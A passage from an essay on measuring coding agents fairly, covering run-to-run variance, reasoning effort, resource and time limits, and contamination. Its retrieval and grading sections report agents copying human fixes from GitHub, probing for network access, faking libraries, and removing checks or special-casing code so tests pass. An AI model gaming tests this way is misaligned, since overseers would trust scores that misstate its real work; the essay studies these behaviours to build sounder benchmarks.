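| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | 88.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.1% | 83.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 73.0% | 84.3% |

The scores on the right count a task as solved if either of two attempts passed, so they are not pass@1 scores. They are realistic only for a user who can check results as reliably as the benchmark's tests do. Kimi K3 with a retry also appears to beat GPT-5.6 Sol without one, although it scored ten points lower when both had a single attempt.

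### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose that the true pass@1 scores of two systems differ by δ points, and that the score of a single run has a standard deviation of σ points. If each system gets *n* runs, the difference between their averages has a standard error of σ√(2 ÷ n). By the usual 5% standard, a tester accepts a difference as real if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For an 80% chance of passing that threshold, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

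δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2 ÷ n)

Solving for *n* gives the number of runs for each system:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² ÷ δ²

With σ at 1.5 points, the median in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues, detecting a 2-point difference requires 9 runs per system (2 × 7.84 × 2.25 ÷ 4 = 8.8, rounded up). Halving the difference quadruples the number, so a 1-point difference requires 36. The other columns of the table use the smallest and largest standard deviations they observed.

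| True difference | σ = 0.7 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The small numbers in the table are optimistic because the formula assumes that the tester already knows σ, which nobody can estimate from one run. The formula also accounts only for random variation between runs on the same tasks, so it can't show whether the result would hold for other tasks.

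These values of σ come from a benchmark with 500 tasks, and scores on shorter benchmarks vary more. If the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 were as unpredictable, σ would be 1.5 × √(500 ÷ 89), or about 3.6 points, and detecting a 2-point difference would take 50 runs. The leaderboard requires at least five attempts per task, according to *DeltaSelect* (2026). Under the same assumption, five runs could reliably detect only differences of about 6 points or more.

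Results on a single task are even noisier. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each, and repeated runs of the same combination typically varied more than the averages did between combinations. When they compared only three runs of each, the weaker combination came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Three attempts were enough to get a better program, but by the same kind of calculation, telling the agents apart would take about 39 to 113 runs each.

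Some testers give proprietary models more runs than open ones. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark in which agents update web applications, reports three runs for each proprietary model and one for each open model. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 varied by about 0.025 between runs, and their averages differed by 0.001. Confirming a gap that small would take 9,800 runs per model, according to the formula. Readers can't tell how much the open models' scores vary between runs, because each model was run only once.

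### What an effort level means

Reasoning effort, with levels such as low, medium, high, extra high and max, can affect a score much more than chance does. Sun and colleagues ran eight models at several levels, including four on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in Terminus 2. Each of these four models' scores comes from one run, and one task is worth 1.1 points.

| Model | Low | Medium | High | Extra high | Max |
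|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna (proprietary) | 49.4% | 52.8% | 62.9% | 70.8% | Not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (proprietary) | 76.4% | 76.4% | 85.4% | 82.0% | Not tested |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 77.5% | Not tested | 80.9% | Not tested | 73.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (open-weight) | 56.2% | Not tested | 64.0% | Not tested | 69.7% |

More reasoning effort usually raised scores. GPT-5.6 Luna gained 21.4 points between low and extra high, more than most scaffold changes produce. But GPT-5.6 Sol did worse at extra high than at high, solving five new tasks and failing eight that it had solved before. With one attempt per task, this three-task drop could easily be chance.

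Effort levels also can't be compared directly across models. Anthropic's *Model configuration* warns that the company calibrates the scale separately for each model, so the same level name stands for different amounts of thinking. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 5.5 at medium effort matched or beat Opus 5 at high effort on coding.

Companies control reasoning effort in different ways. According to Sun and colleagues, OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models to follow effort keywords in their instructions, while Qwen3's thinking budget works by interrupting the model's reasoning. During training, Kimi K3's developers penalized attempts that exceeded a token budget. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses a numeric effort setting instead of named levels. Wei et al. (2026) report in *Exstill* that raising this setting from 25 to 100 increased the model's average on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3% and used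 about 2.5 times as many output tokens.

If a tester doesn't set the effort, the model runs at a default level, which differs between models. *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) found in July that the default was medium for the GPT-5.6 models and high for Claude Fable 5 and Sonnet 5. The default can also depend on the scaffold. According to Anthropic's *Effort*, Sonnet 5.5 defaults to high through the API but to medium in Claude Code. Someone who compared Claude Code with mini-SWE-agent on Sonnet 5.5 and left the effort unset would therefore change both the scaffold and the effort.

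A flaw in the benchmark can exaggerate the benefit of higher reasoning effort. In the original SWE-Bench Pro, agents could sometimes find the human-written fix in the repository's history. On a sample of 44 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol looked up the fix in 15.9% at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort, and its score rose from 61.4% to 77.3%. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the model scored 59.1% at both levels. The sample is small, but the results suggest that much of the original gain came from copying.

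### Limits on turns, tokens and spending

An effort level influences how much a model writes, but it doesn't set a maximum. Anthropic describes the effort level as a behavioral signal and recommends setting a separate, generous limit on output tokens at high effort, because thinking counts toward that limit. Testers may also cap the number of turns, the size of the model's input or the cost of an attempt.

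The same cap on cost or turns can affect systems very differently. Sun and colleagues followed a SWE-Bench Pro rule that counts an attempt as a failure if it costs more than five dollars, even if the patch is correct. This penalizes models with high token prices and any model run at high effort. Vats and Golev limited Goose and OpenHands-SDK to 40 turns, but they could not set a turn limit for OpenCode, which went past 40 turns in 12% of its attempts with one model and 29% with the other. Scaffolds also define a turn differently, and one turn may include several requests to the model.

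Different limits may also explain part of a score gap that looks like a difference between scaffolds. Bjarnason and colleagues found that Devstral-2 scored 63.5% in nano-agent, which allowed 500 tool calls, and 34.9% in R2E-Gym, which allowed 100. They did not test how much of the 28.6-point gap came from the limit. Reporting how many attempts reached each limit would help readers judge this, and testers can usually count them from the logs.

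### Comparing scores at similar cost

Effort levels don't match across models, so cost is often a better basis for comparison. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) reports results for Opus 5 in Claude Code on 25 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The model resolved 17 tasks at low effort, 18 at high and 16 at extra high, while the cost per resolved task rose from $0.75 to $1.89 and then $3.62. Sonnet 5 gained from more effort, resolving 12, 19 and 17 tasks at the same levels. Twenty-five tasks are too few to show which level is best, but the extra spending on Opus 5 brought little or no improvement.

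Higher effort raises costs partly because the agent takes more steps, and the scaffold resends the growing history to the model at each one. On SWE-Bench Pro tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every level, it made an average of 14.7 requests at low effort and 28.4 at extra high, and the cost per task rose from $0.27 to $1.24. Turning reasoning off can also raise costs. Sun and colleagues found that on tasks GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every level, it cost 4.6 times as much with no reasoning as at low effort, because it needed about four times as many requests.

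Sun and colleagues also analyzed published results from DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long engineering tasks (the model DeepSWE-preview is unrelated to it). They calculated success rates and average costs per task for agents that get a second attempt if the first fails the tests. When both attempts use the same reasoning effort, the success rate is pass@2.

| Model | Pass@2 at low effort | Low effort, then extra high | Pass@2 at extra high effort |
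|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.8% ($0.03) | 57.1% ($0.31) | 70.6% ($0.43) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 34.7% ($0.61) | 64.6% ($1.69) | 72.0% ($2.38) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6% ($1.69) | 76.8% ($3.80) | 79.9% ($6.04) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8% ($3.81) | 59.0% ($10.99) | 64.2% ($17.61) |

At low effort, GPT-5.6 Sol looked far better than Luna but cost almost 60 times as much. Luna at extra high effort solved more tasks than Sol at low effort for about a quarter of the price. Sol still had the highest success rate of any model in the table, so it is the better choice for a buyer who cares little about cost.

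Dollar figures have weaknesses too, because prices change and a company can sell a model below what it costs to run. A report should therefore include token counts, split into input, cached input and output, so that readers can recalculate the cost at current prices.

### Shared settings or recommended settings

Testing a new tool or prompt means holding the model, temperature, reasoning effort and limits constant. Comparing models is harder because a shared setting can suit one model and handicap another. Temperature 0, for example, handicapped DeepSWE-preview. Testers can't choose the temperature for some models. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* states that Claude Sonnet 5 ignores temperature, top-p and top-k.

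The developer's recommended sampling settings are usually the fairest choice. The developer might have tuned them on the benchmark, but a tester who picks one setting for every model is more likely to run some models in a way that nobody would use them. The report should give the actual values instead of just saying "default", because defaults differ between evaluation programs. Epoch AI found default temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1.0 in different programs for the same science test. The choice doesn't always matter. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss on that test, the scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that chance could explain.

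Reasoning effort needs different treatment, because developers offer several levels for different budgets. The most informative report gives each model's score and cost at several levels, with the same number of attempts at each. A tester who can afford only one level per model should choose it before seeing any results and set it explicitly. The maximum level shows what a model can do regardless of cost, while the default is closer to what most customers get.

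## Controlling hardware, time limits and internet access

A coding agent installs software, compiles programs and runs tests while it works, so its score also depends on the machine, the time limit and the agent's network access. Extra memory usually adds a few points at most. Access to the internet and to a project's later history added 14 points to one model's score and 21 to another's, because the agents could look up the fix.

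### Memory limits

Testers usually run each attempt in a container with two memory settings. The machine reserves the guaranteed allocation for the container and shuts the container down if it reaches the hard limit. If a task's specification lists 4 GB and the tester uses that number for both settings, an agent that briefly needs 4.1 GB loses its container. If the hard limit were 12 GB instead, the agent could continue.

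Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the company first used those amounts as both the guaranteed minimum and the maximum. Its scores did not match the official leaderboard, and as many as 6% of tasks failed because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. The leaderboard's maintainers used a service that let containers temporarily exceed their allocation.

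Anthropic then tested one Claude model, in one scaffold and on the same tasks, with six resource settings from strict enforcement to no limit. Infrastructure errors fell at every step, from 5.8% under strict enforcement to 2.1% with three times the specified resources and 0.5% with no limit. The model scored 6 points higher with no limit than under strict enforcement, a difference of about five of the 89 tasks that is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01).

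As the memory limit rose to three times the specification, errors fell sharply, but the changes in the score were small enough to be chance (p = 0.40). Most of the attempts that had crashed were failing anyway. Between three times the specification and no limit, errors fell by only 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4, because the extra memory was helping the agent solve tasks it could not solve before.

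The task bn-fit-modify shows how this can happen. It involves fitting a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on each other. Some models start by installing large data-science packages. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory during installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics using only Python's standard library, which needs much less memory. Both approaches are reasonable, but tightening the limit shifts the advantage from models that rely on heavy tools to models that write economical code.

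Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both the guaranteed resources and the hard limit for each task. The hard limit should be high enough to prevent accidental crashes but low enough that any increase in scores is within chance variation. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a hard limit of three times the specified resources worked. Anthropic seems to have adopted this rule itself. *Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a web page summarizing results on the benchmark, reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 82% in runs with the specified resources guaranteed and a hard limit of three times that amount.

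Memory matters less for typical bug fixes. Anthropic ran 227 SWE-bench problems ten times each and found that five times the usual memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. The effect went in the same direction for several Claude models, but Anthropic has not rigorously tested models from other companies. It advises readers to be skeptical of leads below 3 points on agent benchmarks until they know the resource settings matched.

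### Time limits and slow servers

Removing the time limit as well can have a larger effect. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* reports scores for 13 proprietary models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, first with the benchmark's memory and time limits and then with neither. Each score is the average of five runs in the same scaffold. These are some of the results:

| Model | With limits | Without limits |
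|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 73.9% | 83.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 64.7% | 74.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.6% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 62.7% | 74.6% |
| Sonnet 4.0 | 41.8% | 42.5% |

Removing the time limits raised scores by between 0.7 points (Sonnet 4.0) and 11.9 points (GPT-5.2). GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash were nearly tied under the limits, but GPT-5.2 led by 8 points without them. Most of the gains came from a few tasks, such as train-fasttext and make-doom-for-mips, on which agents repeatedly ran out of time.

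This can distort comparisons between open-weight and proprietary models. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* reports that proprietary developers publish scores obtained with the limits, while the Qwen team publishes scores obtained without them. As a result, the open-weight Qwen3.6 27B and Sonnet 4.6 look nearly equal, with published scores of 59.3% and 59.1%. When both ran without limits in the same scaffold, Qwen scored 56.0% and Sonnet 74.2%. The scaffold accounts for some of this gap, since Sonnet also beat its published score by 5.6 points with the limits in place.

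A time limit also makes the score depend on server and network speed. If the company that hosts the model responds slowly or rejects requests, the agent loses working time to waiting and retries. Running many tasks at once on one machine makes them share its network connection, which slows the software downloads that most Terminal-Bench tasks need. Anthropic noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because of traffic on its API, but did not measure the effect. A developer can avoid such delays by reserving hardware for its own tests, but outside testers usually can't, so they may get a lower score for the same model.

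Testers also need a rule for attempts that reach the time limit. When Dan and colleagues tested agents on SWE-Bench Pro V2, they allowed 50 minutes per task, and the harness graded whatever patch existed at the end. Gemini 3.8 Flash ran out of time on 78 of the 642 tasks, but its patches passed on 65 of them. Counting all 78 as failures would have lowered its score from 94.9% to 84.7%.

Terminal-Bench's maintainers used Anthropic's method to set the time, memory and processing power for version 4.0. They ran the tasks with far more resources than they expected agents to need, then chose settings that did not affect the scores. This led to the eight-hour limit, which the strongest models rarely or never reach. Sonnet 5 still ran out of time on some attempts and exceeded the maximum reply length on others. It used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus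 5. The maintainers had not turned on a setting for longer replies that might have helped Sonnet 5.

Such a generous limit helps show what a model can do, but it is less useful to a buyer who needs a fix within the hour. Testers also still need suitable hardware. Some tasks require a graphics processor, and Terminal-Bench's *Run* tells testers to use a service that provides one.

### Looking up the answer during the test

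The human-written fixes for most SWE-bench-style tasks are public. An agent with internet access may find one on the project's website, in a newer release or in an online copy of the benchmark. The container may also include the fix if its copy of the project's history extends past the task's starting point.

*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman, 2025) distinguishes run-time retrieval, in which an agent finds answers during the test, from training-data overlap. Hamin and Edelman work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models. Run-time retrieval can happen even when a benchmark came out after the model, so the model cannot have trained on its tasks. Testers can also prevent it by changing the environment, but they can't remove what a finished model has already learned.

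Successful retrieval seemed rare in 2025. CAISI used a language model to search its records of earlier tests, then had people check the successful cases. Across 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, it found two that OpenAI's o3 had solved after reading a later version of the code. It found none for GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 or the other models it examined, though the search may have missed some.

It was much more common in tests of newer models on SWE-Bench Pro. While preparing version 2, Dan and colleagues discovered that a frontier model, which they don't name, had copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. Only 237 of those results held up once they blocked GitHub. The loss was:

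351 − 237 = 114 tasks

114 ÷ 731 = 15.6 percentage points

This is a gross loss, which doesn't subtract any tasks that the model failed in the first test but solved in the second. Dan and colleagues don't report how many such tasks there were.

The coding company Cursor found a similar drop when it tested models on SWE-Bench Pro with and without access to the public web and the project's history. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports that, without that access, Opus 4.8 at maximum effort fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Cursor has an interest in casting doubt on public scores, since it sells a product that competes with Anthropic's and promotes its own private benchmark. But the finding is more credible because Cursor's own model lost the most.

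Jain also had an AI auditor read all 731 of Opus 4.8's trajectories without seeing which attempts had passed. The auditor concluded that the model had found the fix online in 57% of attempts and in the project's history in 9%, and that the model had retrieved the fix in 63% of successful attempts.

A model may retrieve a fix for a task it could have solved without it. Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix in about 400 of its successful attempts, but its score fell by only about 100 tasks when Cursor blocked access to the sources. The model tested by Dan and colleagues lost 114 of the 351 tasks, or 32%. Both models could apparently have solved most of these tasks without copying. Counting every retrieval as a failure would have reduced Opus 4.8's score to about 32%, far below the 73.0% it achieved without access. Rerunning the task in a closed environment is therefore a much better correction than counting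 the original attempt as a failure.

Dan and colleagues also summarize results from SWE-Bench Pro Verified, another repaired version of the benchmark. Its creators blocked websites that host code, hid files related to the tests and revised 102 tasks. After these changes, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 of its failures became passes. If the comparison covered all 731 public tasks, the net loss of 171 passes would lower the model's score by 23.4 percentage points.

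Some agents with internet access copy less often. On version 2, Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 attempts and downloaded the task's own project in 25, so those visits could have added at most 5 points to its score. On *GameLogicBench* (2026), which tests agents on video game logic, four of five systems retrieved the original source code when the network was open.

How often a model looks for existing answers also depends on its settings. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol looked up fixes far more often at higher reasoning effort. Jain saw more attempts to find answers when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping.

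### How retrieval changes rankings

Retrieval raises some systems' scores much more than others', so it can change their ranking. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* compares scores on the original SWE-Bench Pro, whose containers included later project history, with scores on the same tasks and starting code after that history was removed.

| Model | Later history included | Later history removed |
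|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (proprietary) | 59.9% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder Next (open-weight) | 57.8% | 43.4% |
| Opus 4.6 (proprietary) | 57.5% | 50.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (proprietary) | 54.0% | 54.5% |
| Qwen3.6 27B (open-weight) | 51.4% | 49.7% |

Qwen3-Coder Next appeared to match Opus 4.6 with the later history but was 7 points behind without it. Removing the later history also moved Gemini 3.1 Pro from 3.5 points behind Opus 4.6 to 3.9 points ahead, because Opus 4.6's score fell while Gemini's barely changed.

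An ordinary instruction can greatly increase the effect. In another experiment, the prompt told the Qwen models to study a file's history before editing it, which is sensible advice for a developer. With the later history available, Qwen3.6 27B's score rose from 51.4% to 66.8%, which was 17 points higher than its score without that history. A tester who compared the two prompts without knowing about the leak could easily conclude that the new one had made the agent better at fixing bugs.

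The leak's effect on a model's score can also vary between test setups. Opus 4.6 lost 6.9 points in this comparison, when only the later history was removed, but less than 1 point in Jain's tests, even though Cursor also restricted internet access. The scaffolds and prompts differed. For Claude models, *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* used prompts that set a target of at least 50 tool calls, which may have led Opus 4.6 to look through more of the history. Subtracting a correction measured in one scaffold from a score obtained in another is therefore unreliable.

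Retrieval can also make progress between model generations look faster than it was. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which has similar tasks in several programming languages, Opus 4.8 led Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points in Cursor's standard setup, with both at maximum effort. The lead fell to 6.0 points in the restricted setup. Composer 2.5 and GPT-5.4 at extra-high effort had nearly the same standard scores, 79.2% and 79.0%, but Composer scored 3.6 points lower than GPT-5.4 under the restrictions.

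### Preventing retrieval and tampering

Dan and colleagues designed what they call a locked protocol for SWE-Bench Pro V2. While the agent works, its container can connect only to the model. Some scaffolds have web search tools that run on a company's servers, outside the container, so the testers turn those off separately. They restore the network connection for grading, because 32 tasks download software while the tests run.

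Other testers leave more of the network open. Jain's setup allows connections to approved registries of software libraries so that agents can install the packages they need. But a registry may carry a newer release of the project the agent is supposed to fix, and CAISI found that o3 had used a package manager to get later code. Blocking known websites one by one is weaker still because, as Epoch AI notes, the list needs constant maintenance. The most reliable option is to install the necessary software in advance and allow no other connections.

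Testers should remove only the project history that comes after the task's starting point. A real developer would have the earlier history and might learn from it why the code is written as it is. Cursor replaced the whole history with a single entry, which is safe but also removes this legitimate information. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) describes a rule that bans common commands for reading history. If a scaffold can't enforce the ban, the testers count any successful attempt that used one of those commands as a failure, even if the agent saw only changes from before the starting point.

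Smaller clues may remain, but they are much less useful when agents cannot access the answer. In *DistDebug-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on diagnosing faults in distributed systems, folder names revealed the number of the original bug report. Agents searched the workspace for that number in 34 of 1,440 attempts. None found the fix, and those attempts scored lower than other attempts by the same systems.

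Grading also needs protection from the agent's changes. The original SWE-Bench Pro harness ran the hidden tests in the container the agent had just used, so changes outside the patch could affect the result. Dan and colleagues showed that a script that fixed nothing could pass by tampering with the software that ran the tests. Their new harness saves the patch, applies it to a fresh copy of the container and runs the tests there. If the grades from the two containers differ, it grades the patch twice more in clean containers and uses the majority result.

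When agents could not download a software library, they sometimes made a fake version of it outside the patch. Gemini did this in three tasks, and Opus 5 and Inkling also faked a library. All of these attempts passed in the agent's own container and failed in a clean one.

Grading in a clean container can also protect honest agents. In their comparison of scaffolds, Dan and colleagues graded the work in the agents' own containers. Two scaffolds came with a version of Node (which runs JavaScript programs) that differed from the grader's. The mismatch crashed the grader in 13 attempts, which counted as failures. A clean container would probably have avoided this.

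Locking an environment can break tasks that used to work, so Dan and colleagues checked that every reference patch still passed and that an empty patch failed on every task. Anyone who changes the network or grading setup can run this test with little effort, but it doesn't show whether an agent can still get the tools it needs while working.

Some tampering can survive all of these measures. For example, a fake library inside the patch will be copied into the clean container. CAISI found five SWE-bench Verified tasks that o4-mini passed by removing checks from the code or adding special cases that would not work as a real fix. Snorkel AI (2026) notes that the ProgramBench team saw agents exploit ProgramBench even with the internet blocked. Testers therefore also have to examine patches and trajectories.

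Reading a small sample is not enough if cheating is rare. If 2 of 498 attempts involve retrieval, as with o3, a tester who reads 50 attempts at random has a 19% chance of seeing at least one of the two. CAISI recommends using AI tools to search the full set, and it confirmed the successful cases in its own study by hand. Even a perfect audit for retrieval would not detect fixes memorized in training, because an agent can write those without looking anything up.

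### Whether agents should have internet access

Testing coding agents without internet access may seem unrealistic because developers use the internet all the time. Bug reports can also link to pages or images that explain the problem. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* acknowledges that blocking web access may hide some of this information, but treats leaked answers as the more serious risk.

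CAISI gives the best reply to this objection. A developer fixing a new bug can read documentation and look at similar problems, but can't copy a fix that doesn't exist yet. When the bug is old and public, an agent with internet access can find both the documentation and the fix. Allowing access therefore makes the test too easy, but blocking it may underrate agents that are good at finding and using documentation.

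On these benchmarks, the first error seems to be larger. Under the same restrictions, Opus 4.6 lost less than a point on SWE-Bench Pro, while Opus 4.8 lost about 14, so the lack of ordinary web access can't have made the tasks much harder for Opus 4.6. As a newer model, Opus 4.8 might make better use of documentation, which could explain some of its loss, but its trajectories show that it was often looking for the fix itself. Snorkel AI reports a similar case from its own benchmark, where Fable 5 guessed that a task matched a change in a public project and decided to check for network access so it could find that change.

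If a benchmark's fixes are not public, testers can leave internet access on. This is one reason Jain prefers tasks from private code. Such tasks also suit comparisons of products as customers use them, but outsiders can't inspect the tasks or repeat the test. For public tasks based on old bugs, a score obtained without internet access is better evidence of an agent's ability to fix bugs. Testers who also report a score with internet access should label it separately.

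Many published scores, including Anthropic's 81.2% for Fable 5.1 on SWE-Bench Pro, are reported without saying what internet access the agent had. Changing access alone moved Opus 4.8's score on that benchmark by 14 points, so a 10-point lead over a system tested in a closed environment would be weak evidence that Fable 5.1 is better at fixing bugs.

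## Testing for training-data overlap

A closed environment stops an agent from looking up a fix, but the model may have learned the fix in training. Outsiders can rarely see the training data, so they rely on indirect tests. These can give good evidence that a model has seen a task, but they don't measure how many points the overlap added to its score.

### What a model may have seen

People use "contamination" for several kinds of exposure, and not all of them make a score misleading.

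SWE-bench Verified draws its issues from 12 popular Python repositories, and a model has almost certainly trained on them. Brand and Denain note that half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. Familiarity with the code of Django, one of the 12, helps an agent find the right file. That is a fair advantage if the reader wants an agent to work on Django, but it makes the score a worse guide to how the agent will do on a company's private code.

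The model may also have seen the issue and its fix during training. Public training datasets such as The Stack include GitHub issues and pull requests, and later releases of a project usually contain the corrected code. Training on the fix inflates the model's score unfairly, because a bug that is still open has no fix to learn from.

The benchmark's own files pose a greater contamination risk because they contain the issue, the reference patch and the hidden tests together. Records of agents' benchmark runs can leak answers too. *TensorBench* (2026), a benchmark built on a software framework for numerical computing, warns that task descriptions, tests, trajectories and successful patches can all enter later training data. A model could then learn a solution that another agent wrote.

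Training on similar tasks is different from training on the test tasks themselves, because the model may not have seen any of the test. Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) released 21,336 SWE-bench-style tasks in *SWE-rebench*, partly for training agents. Shibaev and colleagues examined seven fine-tuned models that had gained 13 to 33 points on SWE-bench Verified from this kind of training. Such gains are evidence of skill at fixing issues, but not of better programming in general.

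### Searching the training data

The most direct test is to search the training data for the tasks. A tester can split each reference patch into short sequences of tokens and look for the same sequences in the data. A long match shows that the data contained the solution, but not that the model retained it. Finding no match is weaker evidence that the solution was absent, because the data may contain a reworded copy.

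This works only if the developer has published the training data, not just the weights.

Developers can screen their own models. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic looked for signs of memorization in three SWE-bench-style benchmarks before it released Opus 4.7, and left the flagged tasks out of its headline scores. Excluding those tasks may remove some of the score inflation, but a rival's score on the full benchmark is then not comparable until someone recalculates it on the same remaining tasks.

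### Eliciting memorized text

In February 2026, OpenAI tested whether models could recite tasks from SWE-bench Verified. It gave GPT-5 each task's ID, description, reference patch and tests, and had it question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per task. GPT-5 could adapt to earlier replies by changing the instructions, the question and the first words of the other model's answer. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task the reply contained. In the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much.

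One of the recovered patches was for django__django-11099, a bug that let usernames end in a newline. GPT-5's prompt to Gemini 3 Flash contained only the task's ID and a request for the task's text and patch. Gemini described the bug and reproduced both changed lines, with their positions in the file. It had almost certainly seen the fix, but it may have learned to connect the fix with the ID from GitHub rather than from the benchmark's files, because the ID includes the original pull request's number.

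The example from Opus 4.5 is weaker evidence. The model quoted a comment and four lines of code from the Astropy project, nearly word for word. But the fix deleted those lines, so they were in the repository before the fix. GPT-5's question had also revealed that the fix stopped a particular automatic conversion. Opus could have given the same answer after training on a copy of Astropy that predates the fix.

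OpenAI didn't publish the share of tasks that each model could recite, so readers can't use its results to rank the models by overlap. A model that doesn't recite a task when probed may still have seen it in training, since a different question might have drawn out the memorized text.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how often models recall SWE-bench Verified tasks. Experts revealed each issue to a model piece by piece, without any code, and checked its replies for details that were not in the prompt. Every model showed some recall on more than 65% of tasks, and recalled part of the patch or the tests on more than 18%. The 65% includes cases where a model only named an affected file or function, which it might have guessed. The paper does not report rates for tasks newer than the models, which would have shown how often guesses look like recall.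 The 18% is therefore the better indication of how many fixes the models remembered.

Testers can also compare an agent's finished code with the original. *E2E-SWE* (2026), in which agents build whole projects from a specification, measures what share of the 12-token sequences in the agent's code also occur in the original code:

containment = matching sequences ÷ all sequences in the agent's code

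Containment exceeded 75% in 13 cases for Claude Fable 5, 10 for Opus 5 and none for Opus 4.6. Containment that high is hard to reach by chance in a large project, but it would mean little in a one-line fix, because there may be only one natural way to write the line.

Low similarity doesn't rule out overlap either. *SWE Atlas* found that successful patches differed too much from the reference patches to be copies, but a model can remember one useful detail and write the rest itself. In django__django-14725, the hidden tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned an `edit_only` parameter, "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". Remembering that name could decide whether the agent passes, and comparing its patch with the reference patch would not detect this.

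Tasks with unfair tests can provide evidence of overlap. Opus 5 in mini-SWE-agent scored 97.0% on Vals AI's SWE-bench Verified leaderboard of September 1, 2026, failing 15 of the 500 tasks. OpenAI had judged 82 of the 500 extremely difficult or impossible because of their flaws, so Opus 5 passed at least 67 of those. Memorized fixes are a plausible explanation, but the agent might have found some fixes online during the test, and OpenAI's reviewers might have underestimated how well a strong model can guess what a test expects.

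### Naming the file without seeing the code

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models a project's name and the text of an issue, but no code, and asked which file needed fixing. An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched the path of a file in the reference patch. OpenAI's o3 was right on 76% of SWE-bench Verified tasks.

A model usually needs some knowledge of the project to do this, but it may not need to have seen the particular issue. Anyone who knows Django well could guess that a bug in username validation is in `django/contrib/auth/validators.py`. Liang and colleagues therefore repeated the test on other tasks. The numbers in parentheses cover only issues whose text contained no file paths or import statements.

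| Tasks | o3 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (500) | 76% (70%) | 73% (66%) |
| Other SWE-bench tasks (200) | 69% (63%) | 71% (65%) |
| Mostly newer issues from the same projects (217) | 59% (50%) | 56% (47%) |
| Issues from seven other popular projects (245) | 55% (47%) | 56% (42%) |

The paper's summary gives 53% as the highest score on the other projects, but its detailed results list o3 at 55% and Opus 4 at 56%. These projects include NumPy, pandas and PyTorch, which the models had very likely trained on. The bottom row therefore shows roughly how well a model can score through general familiarity with a famous project.

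The 21-point gap between the top and bottom rows for o3 is an imperfect measure of memorization, because reviewers chose the Verified tasks partly for their clear descriptions, which should make the right file easier to guess. The middle rows allow a better comparison because they come from the same projects and neither set passed that review. All ten models did worse on the newer issues, by 9 to 19 points. This is consistent with the models having seen many of the older issues and their fixes, although the newer bugs could also be harder to locate.

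Another experiment by Liang and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They removed the functions that needed fixing from a file and asked the models to write them again. On SWE-bench Verified, 34.9% of the five-token sequences in Opus 4's code matched the corrected original, compared with 28.7% on the other SWE-bench tasks and 18.2% on the newer issues.

Knowing the file in advance might save an agent a few steps without raising its score, since an agent with access to the repository can search for the file.

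### Disguising a familiar repository

Chen and colleagues tested for an effect on the score itself by changing how the code looked without changing what it did. They reworded the issues, renamed the project's files, classes and functions, reordered definitions and rewrote some of the code near the bug. Django's `QuerySet`, for instance, might become `LedgerSuite`. A program translated the agent's commands back to the real names, so the original tests still worked. All the models ran in mini-SWE-agent.

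| Model | Original | Disguised | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | −8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | −11.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | −6.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (300 tasks) | 56.7% | 42.3% | −14.4 |

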